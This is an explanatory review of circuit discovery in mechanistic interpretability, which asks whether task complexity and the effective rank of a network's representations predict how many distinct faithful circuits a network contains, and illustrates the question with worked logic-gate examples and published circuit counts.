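# Whether task properties predict how many distinct circuits a neural network uses

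## What a circuit is and what it means to have more than one

In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, a circuit is a part of a network that reproduces the whole network's behaviour on some task. Researchers look for circuits because a trained network is usually too big to understand whole, but a few dozen of its parts may be manageable. They often find more than one circuit for the same task, and exhaustive searches of tiny networks have found many that agree with the full network on every input. A circuit explanation may therefore be only one of several that the evidence allows. It would help to know in advance when to expect this, and the task's complexity and how much of the network it occupies may offer clues.

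### From network to subgraph

The simplest neural networks are feed-forward networks, which consist of units arranged in layers, each unit holding one number. The first layer holds the input. Each later unit multiplies the number arriving along each of its connections by that connection's weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total, such as replacing negative totals with zero. The last layer holds the output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right, and nobody specifies what the middle units should compute.

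A computational graph is a diagram of this calculation, with a node for each step and an edge wherever one step feeds another. Values travel only forwards, so the graph has no loops. The researcher chooses how much detail to draw. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes that choice as the middle step of an established workflow in circuit research: pick a behaviour and a way to score it, pick a level of detail, then remove as many nodes and edges as possible. In a language model, a node can be a single neuron or a whole attention head, a component that carries information from one word's position to another's. At the coarser level, GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 32,000 edges.

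A circuit is a subgraph made up of some of a network's nodes and edges. For example, one search program kept 68 edges for the task of continuing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year.

### Testing a circuit by ablation

To check that a subgraph performs the task, researchers run the network and ablate everything outside the subgraph, replacing those components' outputs to remove their contribution. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output over many inputs, or its output on a different input (resample ablation). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) preferred averages in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on a constant signal that zeroing removes. An average keeps what is constant across inputs and removes only what varies.

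The same paper has a toy example that shows most of what can go wrong. Its network has two identical, separate chains whose outputs are combined with an OR. The smallest version has four hidden units, and its task is to output the input x, which is 0 or 1. Units a₁ and a₂ pass x along one chain, units b₁ and b₂ pass it along the other, and the output is 1 if at least one chain delivers a 1.

| Hidden units kept | Output for x = 0 and x = 1, other units set to zero | Output for x = 0 and x = 1, other units set to their value on the other input |
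|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| a₁, a₂ | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| b₁, b₂ | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| a₁, b₁ | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| none | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests. Here, M is the full network, C is the circuit, and F is a score on the task, which can be accuracy in the toy network.

A circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. With zero ablation, the a chain and the b chain both pass easily, since each is right on both inputs. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, instead uses the ratio (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)), where ∅ is the network with everything ablated. The ratio is 1 when the circuit recovers the full network's score and 0 when it only matches the score of the fully ablated network. Subtracting F(∅) matters because the fully ablated toy network always answers 0, which is right half the time.

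Completeness is harder to satisfy. A circuit C is complete if it performs similarly to the full network M whenever the same nodes are knocked out of both. Formally, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of nodes in C, where ∖K means "with K knocked out". Suppose C is the *a* chain and K is all of its nodes. Knocking out K leaves nothing of the circuit, so its accuracy drops to a half, but the full network still has its *b* chain and makes no mistakes. The *a* chain is therefore faithful but incomplete, and only the circuit with all four units is complete.

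Minimality is meant to keep useless nodes out of a circuit. It requires that for every node v in the circuit, there is some set of nodes K such that removing v after K substantially hurts performance. All four units meet this requirement. For example, the network needs a₁ once the b chain is removed. But Mueller and colleagues use "minimality" to mean small size, and by that standard each two-unit chain is better than the four-unit circuit.

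The number of circuits in the toy network depends on the ablation method and the criteria a circuit must meet, even though the network and its task stay the same. There are 16 ways to choose which hidden units to keep. With zero ablation, seven of them give a perfect circuit, one that matches the full network on every input. These are the choices that include at least one whole chain. Two of the seven need every unit they keep, and only one of the seven is complete. With resample ablation, only the full network is a perfect circuit, because an ablated chain delivers a false 1 whenever x is 0.

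The same problem arises in larger models. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. They measured the margin between the model's score for the right name and its score for the wrong one. Their circuit of 26 attention heads recovered 87% of the full model's average margin of 3.56. But when they knocked out the heads that copy the right name into the output, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, but it still failed some completeness tests, which remove the same heads from the circuit and the model and compare the resulting margins. The 26 heads have more than 67 million subsets, too many to test, so they tested a sample. The circuit and model stayed close when they removed random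 subsets or whole classes of heads, but a search for bad cases found subsets where the two differed by up to 3.09, nearly the entire average margin. A smaller circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full circuit, so the original study already had at least two faithful circuits for this task, the smaller mostly contained in the larger.

The choice of ablation also matters. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. When they re-tested the indirect-object circuit with other reasonable procedures, some of its scores were above 100% and some were below zero. Their clearest case is a tiny transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that was compiled from a program instead of trained. It reports what share of the characters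 so far are the letter x. One edge carries nothing useful except each character's position, and positions are the same for every input. Resample ablation preserves that information, so the circuit can leave out the edge, but zero ablation removes the information, so the circuit must include it. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone does not define a best circuit. The problem is worse for a count of circuits, because a small change in the test can admit or exclude many subgraphs at once.

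### The habit of looking for one answer

Many papers nonetheless describe each task as having a single circuit. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, point to phrases such as "the IOI circuit" (for indirect object identification) and "the induction circuit". Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two circuits for the indirect-object task with almost no edges in common. They use the name Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis for the underlying belief that each function of a language model is carried out by one mechanism, or nearly one, that has a privileged place in the network. They trace this belief through earlier definitions of a circuit, though not every quotation they give is strong evidence. Wang and colleagues wrote of "an induced subgraph", which allows for others. They designed the completeness test because they expected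 redundancy, and they dealt with it by gathering all the copies into one big circuit. Conmy and colleagues are a better example, since they ask whether a search method finds "the subgraph corresponding to the underlying algorithm".

Researchers put this way of talking into practice when they scored search methods. Conmy and colleagues took "canonical" circuits from earlier papers and marked each edge that a method returned as a hit or a false alarm, though they called these measures imperfect. This scoring penalizes a method that finds a different but equally faithful circuit. For example, three search methods that used resample ablation seemed to fail on the compiled transformer when they were judged against a reference circuit that assumed zero ablation. Miller and colleagues adjusted two of the methods to work on edges and re-scored all three against the circuit that resample ablation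 requires. All three recovered it perfectly.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) took more care to ensure that each network had only one correct circuit. They trained 86 small transformers, each to contain a known circuit, and penalized changes in output caused by tampering with components outside that circuit. The penalty discourages backup copies of the circuit from forming elsewhere in the network. They also checked that search methods behave similarly on these networks and on ordinarily trained ones, which supports using the benchmark to compare methods. The benchmark is less suited to showing how a method handles a network with several valid circuits, because the penalty discourages such networks.

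Chen and colleagues put *MIB* in the same category because it favours circuits that keep performance high with few components. This is only partly fair. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network up to all of it, and compute the area under the resulting curve. Two circuits with no edges in common would score the same if they were equally small and equally faithful. Circuits that stay faithful at smaller sizes score higher, and a reader can easily mistake the smallest circuit found for the mechanism. *MIB* also includes one model with a built-in circuit, where the score does depend on recovering the right edges.

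### Three different counts

"How many circuits are there?" can mean at least three things, and the answers need not move together.

Circuit multiplicity is the number of different circuits in one network that pass the same test for the same task. It is seven for the toy network with zero ablation. Multiplicity depends on the test, the level of detail in the graph, and whether the count includes circuits with unnecessary components.

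A causal pathway is a route from input to output that computes the answer in one particular way, and several circuits can be copies or variants of one pathway. The toy network has two redundant circuits but only one pathway, because both chains just pass x along. A network that computes exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, could do so in different ways. It could work out "at least one" and "both" and subtract, or it could work out "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first" and combine those. The two methods always give the same output, but their intermediate values differ. When both inputs are 1, the first method has two active units and the second has none. A network that contained both methods would have two pathways, however many copies of each it had. In practice, the number of circuits can be very different from the number of pathways.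 Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models and found that circuits with different edges were doing the same computation.

Solution degeneracy is the variation among separately trained networks that solve the same task equally well. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, compare it to a classroom where everyone gets the right answer, some by algebra, some by geometry and some by memorising a pattern. Degeneracy is separate from the number of circuits in each network, since a hundred networks might all contain the same seven circuits, or each might contain a single circuit that differs from all the others.

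Early results suggest that a property of the task can push these counts in different directions. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper on small networks that learn logical functions, reports that simpler tasks leave a network with one causal pathway but more redundant circuits. Comparisons between networks also give mixed results. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry a memory forward. On harder tasks, the networks' activity over time became more alike while their weights became less alike. The two papers don't contradict each other, because they study different kinds of network and use different notions of difficulty. But whether "simple tasks have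 more solutions" is true may depend on which count is meant.

### Why a prediction would be useful

Each count matters for a different use of a circuit. Someone who wants to switch off a behaviour needs to know about redundant copies. In GPT-2 small, for example, removing the obvious components barely affected the model's performance because backup heads compensated. Someone who wants to describe the algorithm can ignore copies, because describing one is enough, but a second pathway would make the description wrong or at best partial. A neuroscientist who uses trained networks as models of the brain has to ask, as Huang and Rajan do, how far to trust conclusions from a single network when another might have solved the task differently.

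Currently, the main way to find out whether a network has more than one circuit for a task is to keep searching. Trying every subgraph is possible only in very small networks, since each additional unit doubles the number of subsets. In a language model, a failure to find a second circuit may reflect the search method more than the model. Possible predictors of the number of circuits include the complexity of the task, which studies measure in several ways, and the effective rank of the network's internal representation, roughly the number of dimensions that its activity really uses. If either were a reliable predictor, a researcher could tell before starting whether the first faithful circuit was likely to be the only one, or whether to keep looking before calling it the explanation.

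## Counting every circuit in a small network

A search that skips some subgraphs cannot show how many circuits a network has. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training tiny networks, with two inputs and a handful of hidden units, to compute logic gates. They then tested the subgraphs one by one. Logic gates also make the possible explanations easy to list. Each explanation is a formula built from simpler gates, plus a statement of which unit computes which gate.

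### From circuits to formulas

Their main example computes exclusive-or (XOR). It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. That makes 18 connections, so there are at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to choose which ones to keep. Méloux and colleagues ran each candidate circuit as if it were a separate network, deleting everything outside it, which amounts to zero ablation. They then computed its circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different answers:

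circuit error = 1 − (1/|X|) Σ 1[C(x) = M(x)], summed over every x in X

Here X is the set of test inputs, C is the circuit, M is the full network, and 1[…] is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A perfect circuit has an error of 0, and the XOR network had 85 of them.

Méloux and colleagues next worked out what each perfect circuit could be computing. A unit's activation can be a number such as 0.4, but logic gates use only 0s and 1s, so each unit needs a cut-off above which its activation counts as 1. They worked forwards from the inputs, layer by layer, recording each unit's activation for every combination of 0s and 1s that could reach it and listing every cut-off that separates the low activations from the high ones. For example, if a unit's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1, a cut-off of 0.3 makes it an OR gate and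 a cut-off of 0.7 makes it an AND gate. The search follows both options into the next layer, where each may branch again, and drops an option if some later unit has no workable cut-off.

The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. This is an undercount, because the method leaves out interpretations that spread one gate over several units. *Paper Spotlight* (2025), a blog post about the paper, gives an example using a hand-built XOR network with three hidden units. Two of them pass on the inputs A and B, and the third, C, is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The output unit computes A + B − 2C and gives 1 if the total is above a half. The sum can be grouped as (A − C) + (B − C), which reads as "A but not B, or B but not A". It can also be grouped as (A + B − C) + (1 − C), with the cut-off raised by 1 to match, which reads as "at least one, and not both".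 The network needs all three hidden units, so it contains only one circuit, but that circuit has two interpretations.

### One circuit, two formulas

Méloux and colleagues also describe a second XOR network of the same shape. They searched it exhaustively and found 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations, an average of 1,936 per circuit. One of the sparser circuits has 24 interpretations and keeps four hidden units, p and q in the first layer and r and s in the second. The table shows two of its interpretations, which are the same for all four hidden units but differ for the output. The arrow means "implies", so p → q is 0 only when p is 1 and q is 0.

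| A, B | p: not both | q: neither | r: p → q | s: p or q | Output read as "not r" | Output read as "s and not r" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the first reading gives the formula

¬(¬(A ∧ B) → ¬(A ∨ B))

and the second gives

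¬((¬(A ∧ B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B)) → (¬(A ∧ B) → ¬(A ∨ B))).

The output depends on s in the second formula but not in the first. But the two formulas would give different outputs only if r and s were both 0, and no input makes that happen.

The full list for this circuit contains many such pairs. Its 24 interpretations fall into six groups of four. The four interpretations in a group assign each unit the same value on any given input, and their gate labels differ only for combinations of values that never occur. The groups differ in their cut-offs. For example, one first-layer unit is "not both" with a cut-off of −0.003 and "neither" with a cut-off of 0.321, because its activation drops each time another input is 1. Swapping the roles of p and q turns three of the groups into the other three. Someone who wanted to know how this circuit computes XOR might reasonably count three interpretations, or six,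 but would have little use for all 24.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit. In underspecification, the evidence is too thin to choose between them. In overdetermination, the system contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour. The two formulas in the table are a case of underspecification, and one more experiment could decide between them. In this experiment, the circuit runs on A = 0 and B = 1, where r is 0, but with s set to 0, the value it has when both inputs are 1. The first formula predicts an output of 1, and the second predicts 0.

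### Starting from the algorithm

Méloux and colleagues' other search relies on experiments of this kind. It starts with an algorithm, here a formula for XOR, and looks for units that could be carrying out each intermediate step. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) defined the score this search uses, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

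To compute it, take two inputs, a base b and a source s. Run the network on s and record the values of the chosen units. Then run it on b, but overwrite those units with the recorded values. Do the same with the algorithm, overwriting the step that the units are supposed to carry out, and check whether the two outputs agree. The score is the share of all pairs for which they do:

IIA = (1/|X|²) Σ 1[M(b; V ← s) = H(b; K ← s)], summed over every b and s in X

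M is the network, V is the set of chosen units, H is the algorithm, and K is the matching step. The arrow means "takes its value from the run on". A gate with two inputs has four possible input combinations, and therefore 16 ordered pairs of combinations.

If b and s are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the score for those pairs is ordinary accuracy, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out. Pairs of different inputs make the test harder. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small network that computes AND. One hidden unit has the value 0.45A + 0.05B, the other has the value 0.05A + 0.5B, and the network outputs 1 if their sum is above 1. It gets all four inputs right. The hypothesis to test is that the first unit stands for A and the second for B. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), swapping the first unit gives the algorithm a 1 for both A and B, so it outputs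 1. The network adds 0.45 and 0.5 to get 0.95, so it outputs 0. Six of the 32 possible swaps on the two units fail, for a score of 81.25%.

For their first XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried two formulas, "at least one, and not both" and "A but not B, or B but not A". They called an assignment of steps to units a perfect mapping if every step had an IIA of 1, and used a minimality rule to avoid counting nested versions of the same mapping separately. They found 159 perfect minimal mappings, with some for each formula. This is better evidence of two pathways than the circuit interpretations provide, because every mapping held under interventions, but it doesn't establish that separate parts of the network carry out the two formulas.

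For the second network, Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR, up to a fixed depth, and only four had perfect mappings, 12 in all. All four are ways of writing "at least one, and not both". Two of them differ only in that one negates both steps of the other, and the remaining two repeat a step unnecessarily. The same hidden unit always carries "both" or its negation, while either of two other units can carry "at least one" or its negation. None of the four uses "A but not B" as an intermediate step. So for a single network, the circuit-first search produced 114,230 interpretations, while the algorithm-first search found something close to one pathway, with two interchangeable units for one step. That search could not have found a pathway outside its list of formulas.

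Méloux and colleagues add up the two totals for the first network, 159 and 45,543, and describe most of these explanations as incompatible. They define "incompatible" broadly, to include both explanations that propose different algorithms and explanations that place the same algorithm in different units. A redundant copy of a pathway therefore counts as a conflict.

### What the counts depend on

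The XOR networks were small enough for a complete search, but a network with five units in each hidden layer has 40 connections and more than a trillion subgraphs. When Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment on many networks, they tested only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network's components (a sparsity above 0.3), so their counts for those networks are lower bounds. The undercount is worse for interpretations, because the threshold removes the largest circuits and the number of interpretations grows exponentially with circuit size.

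The count is also higher because the minimality rule applied to mappings but not to circuits, so a perfect circuit and the same circuit with a useless connection added count as two. If a circuit has six connections that make no difference in any combination, it contributes 2⁶ = 64 perfect circuits to the total. A count of 85 could therefore come from many separate circuits or from very few with useless connections added. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the output is the XOR of five components, v₁ to v₅. Since v₂ and v₃ always cancel out, and so do v₄ and v₅, v₁ alone is enough. Adding either pair, or both, gives three more faithful circuits but no new way of computing the output.

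*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) defines a circuit as sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour in isolation. The whole network is sufficient by this definition, so an exhaustive count always includes it. A sufficient circuit is minimal if no smaller part of it is also sufficient, and minimum if no sufficient circuit in the network is smaller. Counting only minimal circuits would exclude those with unnecessary parts, reducing the count for the toy network in the previous section from seven perfect circuits to two, one for each chain.

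The counts also depend on comparing final answers instead of raw outputs. If the cut-off at the output is 0.5, a circuit that outputs 0.51 agrees with a network that outputs 0.99. A single wrong answer disqualifies a circuit, but XOR has only four distinct inputs, so a circuit has few chances to fail. Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of agreement is unavoidable in large networks, because the number of possible subgraphs grows so fast that some very different ones must produce nearly the same output. If the network also has a large enough margin between the right answer and the alternative, those subgraphs give exactly the same answer. On this argument, a large network will have many faithful circuits whatever the task, and a raw count will partly measure how many subgraphs there were to try.

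The 85 circuits are perfect under zero ablation, and another kind of ablation could give a very different number, as it did in the toy network. Adolfi and colleagues accept that zero is an arbitrary choice but consider such circuits worth studying, because deleting parts may be a justified way to find circuits in at least some cases.

### A network that reads handwritten digits

To see whether the problem goes away in larger networks, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to distinguish 0s from 1s in MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The network had layers of 784, 128, 128, 3, 3, 3 and 1 units. It was too big for an exhaustive search, so they split it at the first three-unit layer. They ran the training images through the front part and used the three outputs for each image as inputs for a circuit search in the back part, which had layers of 3, 3, 3 and 1 units.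 The search found 3,209 valid circuits.

They reason that any valid circuit in the front part could continue into any of these 3,209, so the full network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209. If a circuit may include the whole front part, then the front part has at least one valid circuit, since the whole part reproduces itself, and the full network has at least 3,209 circuits that give the right answers.

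The count of 3,209 circuits is a sound lower bound, but the circuits are nearly identical. They can all share the entire front part of the network, which has 117,120 connections, and differ only in the back part, which has 21, so any two overlap by more than 99.9%. The example shows that a network trained on real images can contain many circuits, at least in its final layers. It does not show whether the front part, which presumably does most of the digit recognition, can do it in more than one way.

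The increase from 85 circuits to 3,209 partly reflects a larger number of possible subgraphs. With 21 connections there are about 2.1 million, eight times as many as with 18. Perfect circuits rose from about 0.03% of possible subgraphs to about 0.15%. Part of that rise may be due to an easier task, because the front part of the network could have done most of the sorting before the back part received anything.

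Evidence about bigger models has to come from other work. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the problem persists in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) also searches exhaustively, but only through the subsets of a small, preselected group of neurons in a pre-trained language model.

### Is the raw count worth knowing?

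Méloux and colleagues wanted to know whether the usual criteria pick out one explanation, and any count above one means they don't. Of the networks they trained with two to five units per hidden layer, none had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. Even if most of the interpretations are relabellings, a criterion that accepts all of them is too weak to support a claim to have found *the* explanation.

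Whether that is a problem depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues suggest that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, but that someone who wants to understand it does. This is right about prediction on familiar inputs, where all perfect circuits agree by definition. It is less convincing for control, because redundant copies can keep a behaviour going after one circuit is switched off. In language models, circuits that pass the same test may not be interchangeable, and *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that those in its own set were not.

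A high count is also weak evidence about what a network learned. Méloux and colleagues found multiple explanations even in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate, so a network can have many circuits without any learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites their work as evidence that interpretability methods can produce explanations for random networks. The comparison to false signs of brain activity in a dead salmon is a little unfair here, because an untrained network that computes XOR does contain circuits that compute it.

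The raw count is least useful for comparing tasks. Each harmless connection can double the count, so a task that leaves a few more connections idle can appear to have many times more circuits, even if the number of pathways is the same. This could affect Méloux and colleagues' finding that networks trained on several gates at once tend to have fewer explanations, since those networks probably leave fewer connections idle.

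Adolfi and colleagues define some quantities that would be easier to interpret. One is the set of units that every minimal circuit contains, so no circuit for the task works without them. Another is how many units a researcher can remove, whichever ones they choose, before the behaviour breaks. This measures redundancy directly, and padding a circuit with useless connections doesn't change it. Such questions can be very hard to answer in general. Adolfi and colleagues prove that many versions of the search for a sufficient circuit are NP-hard, even in shallow networks, which means that no known method keeps the running time manageable as networks grow. But in a network with 18 connections, the same kind of exhaustive search that found the 85 circuits could compute both quantities.

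## Measuring task complexity and effective rank

To predict a circuit count from a task, a researcher has to describe the task numerically. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports that task complexity strongly predicts whether a small network has more than one circuit. Its tasks are Boolean, so every input and output is 0 or 1. Even Boolean tasks have several measures of complexity, which can rank the same two tasks in opposite orders. Effective rank has an exact formula, but the result can depend on which matrix the researcher applies it to.

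### Counting outputs

The simplest measure of task complexity is the number of outputs that a network learns at once. A network that learns AND and OR has two outputs, and one that also learns XOR has three. This number is easy to vary in an experiment, but an extra output may require almost no new computation. XOR equals OR minus AND, so a network whose hidden units already compute AND and OR needs only two more connections to produce it.

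An extra output can also change the circuit count for reasons that have little to do with the computation. It adds connections, which tends to raise the count because there are more subgraphs to test. It also tends to lower the count, because a circuit now has to match the network on every output.

### Formula length, degree and sensitivity

A natural measure of a single Boolean function's complexity is the length of its shortest formula, counted in mentions of inputs. If the formula may use only AND, OR and NOT, then the AND of two inputs needs two mentions, while XOR needs four, as in (A ∨ B) ∧ ¬(A ∧ B). This length depends on the permitted gates, and a neural network is built from different units. One unit can compute "at least two of A, B and C", whose formula needs five mentions, by adding its inputs and comparing the total with 1.5. No single unit of this kind can compute XOR, although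 its formula is shorter.

Talpir and Schneidman (2026), in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, use two measures that do not depend on a choice of gates. For both, it helps to write false as −1 and true as 1. Every Boolean function is then a weighted sum of products of its inputs, in exactly one way:

AND = −½ + ½A + ½B + ½AB

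XOR = −AB

The Fourier degree is the number of inputs in the largest product that has a non-zero weight. A function of low degree depends only on small groups of inputs. AND and XOR on N bits both have degree N, but Talpir and Schneidman point out that XOR is much harder to compute.

Their other measure, total influence (also called average sensitivity), separates the two. It is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. XOR on five bits has a total influence of 5 because every flip changes the output. AND on five bits has a total influence of 5/16 because flipping a bit changes the output only when the other four are all 1.

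| Function | Input mentions in shortest formula | Fourier degree | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A AND B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A XOR B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| At least two of A, B and C | 5 | 3 | 1.5 |

The last function has a longer formula and a higher degree than XOR, but its total influence is lower. Ranking it as less complex than XOR, as total influence does, fits better with what a single unit can do.

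A more direct measure of a function's difficulty is how many networks learn it. Talpir and Schneidman trained all 4,096 possible wirings of a four-neuron recurrent network on all 65,536 Boolean functions of four bits. Every wiring learned the two constant functions, but for most of the other functions, only a small fraction of wirings succeeded. For five bits, they compared 2,000 random functions with 2,000 chosen to match the mix of degree and influence among all functions, and the networks performed about equally well on both sets. This is a weak test of degree and influence, because a large random sample would already have roughly that mix.

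### What the inputs contribute

A task also includes the inputs a network has to handle. Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures their variety, where p is the probability of each input. Four equally likely inputs have an entropy of 2 bits. If the input 10 never appears and the other three are equally likely, the entropy falls to 1.58 bits. The task also becomes easier, because AND now always equals A and OR always equals B, so the network can copy its inputs.

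Leaving out an input could therefore raise the circuit count in two ways. The network may learn something simpler, and each circuit has one fewer chance to fail the test. To tell these two effects apart, a researcher would have to vary the training inputs and the test inputs separately.

Entropy also increases with variety that makes no difference to the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, uses very similar circuits for subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish. A mixture of English and Spanish prompts would have more entropy than English prompts alone, but the mechanism would apparently change little.

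Another property of the inputs is how many times over they contain the evidence for the answer. Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024), in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, split images into components, from coarse patterns to fine ones, and trained separate networks on different components. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, networks reached more than 60% accuracy with every band of spatial frequencies. People could not recognise the images produced from one band, but a network trained on them reached 65%. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, five of the 3,072 dimensions account for 90% of the variation between images. A network that saw only the band with the least variation scored 20%, twice the accuracy of guessing.

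Ramesh and colleagues also estimated how pairs of bands share information about the label. Information is redundant if either band alone provides it, unique if only one does, and synergistic if it requires both. They found a lot of redundant and synergistic information and very little unique information outside the band with the most variation. These estimates assume that images and labels jointly follow a Gaussian distribution, which they accept may be a poor approximation. In XOR on random bits, by contrast, all the information is synergistic, because knowing one input leaves the answer at even odds and knowing both settles it.

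Redundant evidence lets a network build several circuits that read different parts of the input, but the network may not do so. The high scores on single bands came from separate networks, each trained on one band. When Ramesh and colleagues trained networks on complete images and then tested them on the components, the networks relied mainly on the components with the most variation.

### Effective rank

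The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it contains. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value σ that measures how much that direction contributes to the matrix. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so a direction that contributes very little counts as much as one that dominates.

Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), introduced a continuous alternative for signal processing. They wanted to adjust parameters until a matrix lost a dimension, and ordinary rank is useless for this because it gives no sign of getting closer. Their measure first turns the singular values into shares:

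pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ

It then takes the entropy of the shares and converts it back into a number of directions:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective rank is k when k directions have equal shares and the rest have none. It is never higher than the ordinary rank, and multiplying the matrix by a nonzero constant does not change it. Roy and Vetterli illustrate it with a 4 × 4 matrix whose rows become more alike as a correlation ρ increases. The effective rank falls from 4 when ρ is 0 to about 3.08 when ρ is 0.5 and about 1.49 when ρ is 0.9, while the ordinary rank stays at 4.

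Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers often use a different continuous measure, the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ = σᵢ²

*Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020) shows that the entropy-based measure and the participation ratio both convert an entropy into a number of equally used dimensions. The participation ratio is usually lower because its kind of entropy gives more weight to the largest dimensions. For example, when 617,180 people answered a questionnaire on 30 personality traits, the entropy-based measure of their answers was 17.47 and the participation ratio was 10.78.

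Del Giudice applies the entropy formula to the λᵢ instead of the σᵢ, which also changes the result. Noise tends to raise the estimated dimensionality, and small samples tend to lower it. Effective ranks are therefore comparable only if they come from the same formula, the same kind of matrix and similar amounts of data.

### A worked example with logic gates

To compute the effective rank of a set of tasks, write their truth tables over the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 as columns and subtract each column's mean. For AND and OR, this gives:

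| Input | AND | OR | AND minus its mean | OR minus its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | −¼ | −¾ |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | −¼ | ¼ |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | −¼ | ¼ |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | ¾ | ¼ |

The last two columns form a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.707. Their shares are 0.586 and 0.414, the entropy is 0.678, and the effective rank is e^0.678, or about 1.97.

A third gate could be XOR, or it could be IMP ("A implies B"), which is 0 only when A is 1 and B is 0.

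| Outputs | Singular values | Matrix rank | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, OR | 1, 0.71 | 2 | 1.97 | 1.80 |
| AND, OR, XOR | 1.22, 1, 0 | 2 | 1.99 | 1.92 |
| AND, OR, IMP | 1, 1, 0.5 | 3 | 2.87 | 2.45 |

Adding either XOR or IMP increases the number of outputs by one, but effective rank barely changes with XOR and rises by 0.9 with IMP. This is because XOR equals OR minus AND and so adds no new direction, while IMP does add one.

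Effective rank also stops growing long before the number of outputs does. Each column has four entries that sum to zero, so no set of two-input gates can have a rank above 3. The set of all 16 gates has an effective rank of exactly 3, and so does the set of A, B and XOR.

The effective rank of the targets also cannot distinguish between tasks that have a single output. AND and XOR each have an effective rank of 1 on their own, although XOR is more sensitive and harder to compute. Effective rank measures how varied a set of outputs is, and a set of very hard outputs can be less varied than a set of easy ones.

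### Targets and hidden activations

The matrices above contain target outputs, which are the same for every network that learns the task. A researcher can instead build a matrix of activations, with one column for each hidden unit. The effective rank of this matrix depends on the network as well as the task. It cannot exceed the number of hidden units, and it can change during training even though the task stays the same.

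For XOR, the target has an effective rank of 1, but the hidden activations can have a higher one. If each hidden unit's value is 0 or 1, the activations have an effective rank of 1.97 for either of XOR's two pathways ("at least one" with "both", or "A but not B" with "B but not A"). Two complete copies of one pathway still give 1.97, because repeating every column multiplies all the singular values by the same amount. If the network contains both pathways, its activations have an effective rank of 3.

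In this example, a second pathway raises the effective rank of the hidden activations, but redundant copies do not change it. Effective rank could also rise for other reasons, such as units whose activity does not affect the output, so a high value would not prove that there were two pathways.

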